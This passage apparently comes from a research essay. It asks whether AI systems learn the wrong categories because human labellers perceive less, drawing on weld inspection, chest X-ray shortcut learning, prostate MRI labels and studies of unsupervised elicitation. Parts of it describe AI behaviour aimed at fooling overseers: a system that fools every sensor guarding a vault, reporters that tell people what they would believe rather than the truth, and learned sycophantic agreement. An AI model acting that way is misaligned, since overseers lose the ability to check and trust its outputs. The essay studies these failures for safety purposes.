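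This is less reassuring about hidden cracks, because a capable system could easily represent how a weld looks to an inspector. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that training may correct scattered errors but tends to teach the model systematic ones that follow a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) also found that when the test data differed from the training data, the stronger model often did worse than its weak supervisors.

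A direct test needs a task that models do better than people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asks which is more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check the answers. Five people were right 60% of the time on the test pairs and 53.8% on the pairs used as examples for the model. A language model given the correct labels for its examples reached 80%, but it did not show its full ability when given the human labels instead.

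Wen and colleagues also tried a method that uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. This also reached 80%, but it did no better than guessing when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the model's concept of a good poem corresponded to this preference, and the method could not discover it. Removing human labels therefore avoids errors caused by people's blind spots, but it also leaves people unable to specify which category they want.

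Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that such methods can settle on the wrong category. They gave a model pairs of solutions to maths problems and added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. In real use there might be no correct labels to reveal this, so the failure could stay hidden until it caused serious harm.

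### A clue that works only in some hospitals

Correct labels can still mislead a system if a signal that people miss happens to accompany the category. For example, the dogs learned to recognise how hospitals had prepared urine samples, instead of which samples came from men with cancer.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied the problem with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured the probability that the network would score a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5.

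The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The first score was inflated because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays than in the NIH ones. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without it, so ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one was enough to score 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

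Another network could tell where an X-ray came from almost perfectly, recognising 99.95% of those from the NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. To see whether networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but changed how it was divided:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Score on new X-rays from both | Score in Indiana |
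|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted its diagnosis, the better the network did on familiar hospitals and the more its performance dropped in Indiana. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. They are still informative because the measure depends only on how the network ranks the X-rays, so adding the same amount to every Indiana X-ray's score would not have changed it. The network must have either learned less about lungs or responded to misleading clues that varied among the Indiana X-rays.

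Some clues were easy to see, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. But most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify it as coming from the NIH, and Zech and colleagues suspected that this was due to subtle differences in how hospitals took, processed or compressed the images. The Mount Sinai emergency department had stored its images with light and dark reversed, which the researchers discovered only by looking through them by hand. So the gap was partly in what people could see and partly in what they had thought to look for.

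The hospitals also used different labelling standards. Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more lenient standard than at the other two. Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from may therefore have helped predict how leniently it was labelled, as well as whether the patient had pneumonia.

Removing known clues may not be enough. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia after removing large age differences, traces of low-resolution files and everything outside the lungs. The networks still used clues to where the images came from.

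Testing a network at another hospital reveals clues that fail there, but some misleading clues work almost everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube in the chest, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then do well at every hospital on patients already being treated but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

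### Judgements that people can't check

Now suppose that a system has the right category and uses reliable evidence. It flags an X-ray in which radiologists see nothing wrong. They can't tell from the image whether it has detected early pneumonia or responded to the scanner. They lose the benefit of its sharper perception if they overrule it whenever they disagree, but they are no longer checking it if they always accept its answer.

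Researchers who trained networks to tell a patient's sex or race from medical images could check the networks' answers against records. When no record exists, people need another way to find out whether the answers are correct.

One way to sharpen perception is to give people an instrument. The weld inspectors could use ultrasound themselves, and would then label the 50 cracked welds correctly. An instrument has to respond to what people care about and stay accurate when the system is acting. Christiano and colleagues recommend installing many independent sensors in the vault, but don't want to rely on this. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every sensor, and they think it would be dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

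People can also wait for an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's view of the original evidence. Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, did this for prostate cancer, where about a fifth of tumours are hardly visible or invisible on an MRI scan. They used scans of 75 men who later had their prostates removed. Technicians used a mould printed from each man's scan to cut his prostate into matching slices. A pathologist and a computer program separately identified the cancer in the slices, and software transferred the results to the scan.

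The regions the radiologists outlined were about 68% as large as the tumours found in the tissue, and they were often in the wrong place. The overlap between the outlines and the tumours scored only 0.24 to 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. Networks trained on the radiologists' labels did worse than those trained on labels from the tissue, as we would expect if the radiologists had passed on their blind spots. Networks trained on the program's labels scored 0.91 to 0.94 at detecting aggressive tumours in other men who had surgery, and 0.87 to 0.88 in 275 men who had only had biopsies.

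These labels required surgery, careful alignment and experts who can disagree about how aggressive a tumour is. Outcomes also have to arrive before a mistake does too much damage, so people can't wait to see whether a plan that could be catastrophic works. Past outcomes help only with similar cases, so they are of little use in judging a plan that the system picked from millions because it scored highest.

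Another remedy is to translate the signal into something people can perceive, as researchers did when they taught eye doctors the differences between men's and women's retinas. This works only if people can grasp the signal and trust the translation. Christiano and colleagues considered having one person secretly tamper with the vault and then label what had happened, so that the labels would include tricks an observer would miss. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would still fail to report tricks beyond human understanding. Having AI systems teach people more about the world would help them understand more of these tricks, but it might take far more computing power than building the original system.

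People could instead tell the system how unreliable their feedback is. Harris and colleagues trained a language model to judge answers to simple sums, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each training example described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When they described a strict evaluator after training, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. The method worked well in only six of nine runs. The researchers also knew exactly how the feedback was flawed, whereas inspectors who have never heard of hidden cracks couldn't describe that flaw in their own feedback.

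Lang and colleagues showed that even a system that knows exactly what a person believes can recover the person's true preferences from their choices only in some cases. For instance, if two outcomes always look the same to a person who thinks them equally likely, the person's choices may reveal only the average value of the two.

Some methods can also find wrong labels after training. The method in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) examines a network that has already learned almost all of its wrong labels. On a version of CIFAR-10 with many human mistakes, it rated a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one about 95% of the time. But it might not find the hidden cracks. If a network has learned which welds look sound, the 50 cracked welds fit its rule perfectly, so they may not stand out as exceptions.

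### Cause or category?

On the most direct reading of these cases, the claim is false. The inspectors had an ordinary idea of a sound weld. The system differed from them in having ultrasound, and it could still learn to approve cracked welds. If the inspectors had also had ultrasound, training would have favoured the right model, so the gap in perception made the failure possible.

A defender of the claim can reply that the trained system no longer has the category people meant, because it sorts welds by whether they look sound to an inspector. Suppose we give this system a clearer ultrasound scan of a cracked weld but don't show the scan to the inspectors. The system will still approve the weld. It will change its answer once the inspectors see the scan, because the weld will no longer look sound to them. A system that had the inspectors' own category and had only missed the crack would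 change its answer as soon as it received the scan. By this test, a difference in perception became a difference in categories during training.

Christiano and colleagues' vault example also supports the defender in another way. They worry that a predictor might describe the room in terms so unlike ours, such as the positions of atoms, that translating them would be more complicated than simulating a person. Training that prefers simple models could then produce one that simulates a person, even if every label were correct. In that case a difference in concepts would cause the failure even if the labellers' eyesight were not at fault.

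The pneumonia network doesn't clearly fit either side. It ranked X-rays better than chance within each hospital, so it had learned more than how to recognise Mount Sinai. It may have been using the hospital as evidence of pneumonia, as a doctor reasonably might on hearing that a third of a hospital's X-rays show the disease. In that case, it had the right category but relied on a clue that failed in Indiana. Its scores would look the same if it had a different category, in which "pneumonia" partly meant coming from a certain kind of hospital.

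The difficulty of checking is the hardest case for the defender because it remains even when the system has learned exactly the right category. People have to decide whether to rely on a system before they know which category it has learned, so they can't tell whether the defender is right to say that the specification succeeded and only the checking failed. The model that tracks soundness and the one that tracks appearance agree on every weld the inspectors can judge correctly, so the gap in perception can hide a difference in categories even when it didn't cause one.

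The word "only" is therefore defensible for a finished system, since a system that has the human category doesn't misapply it just because it senses more. But the word is wrong for the process of specifying a task, because people's limited perception can determine which category the system learns and whether they notice. Giving the inspectors ultrasound before they label the welds can prevent this problem. After the welds are labelled, the system would need new labels even if its own ultrasound improved.
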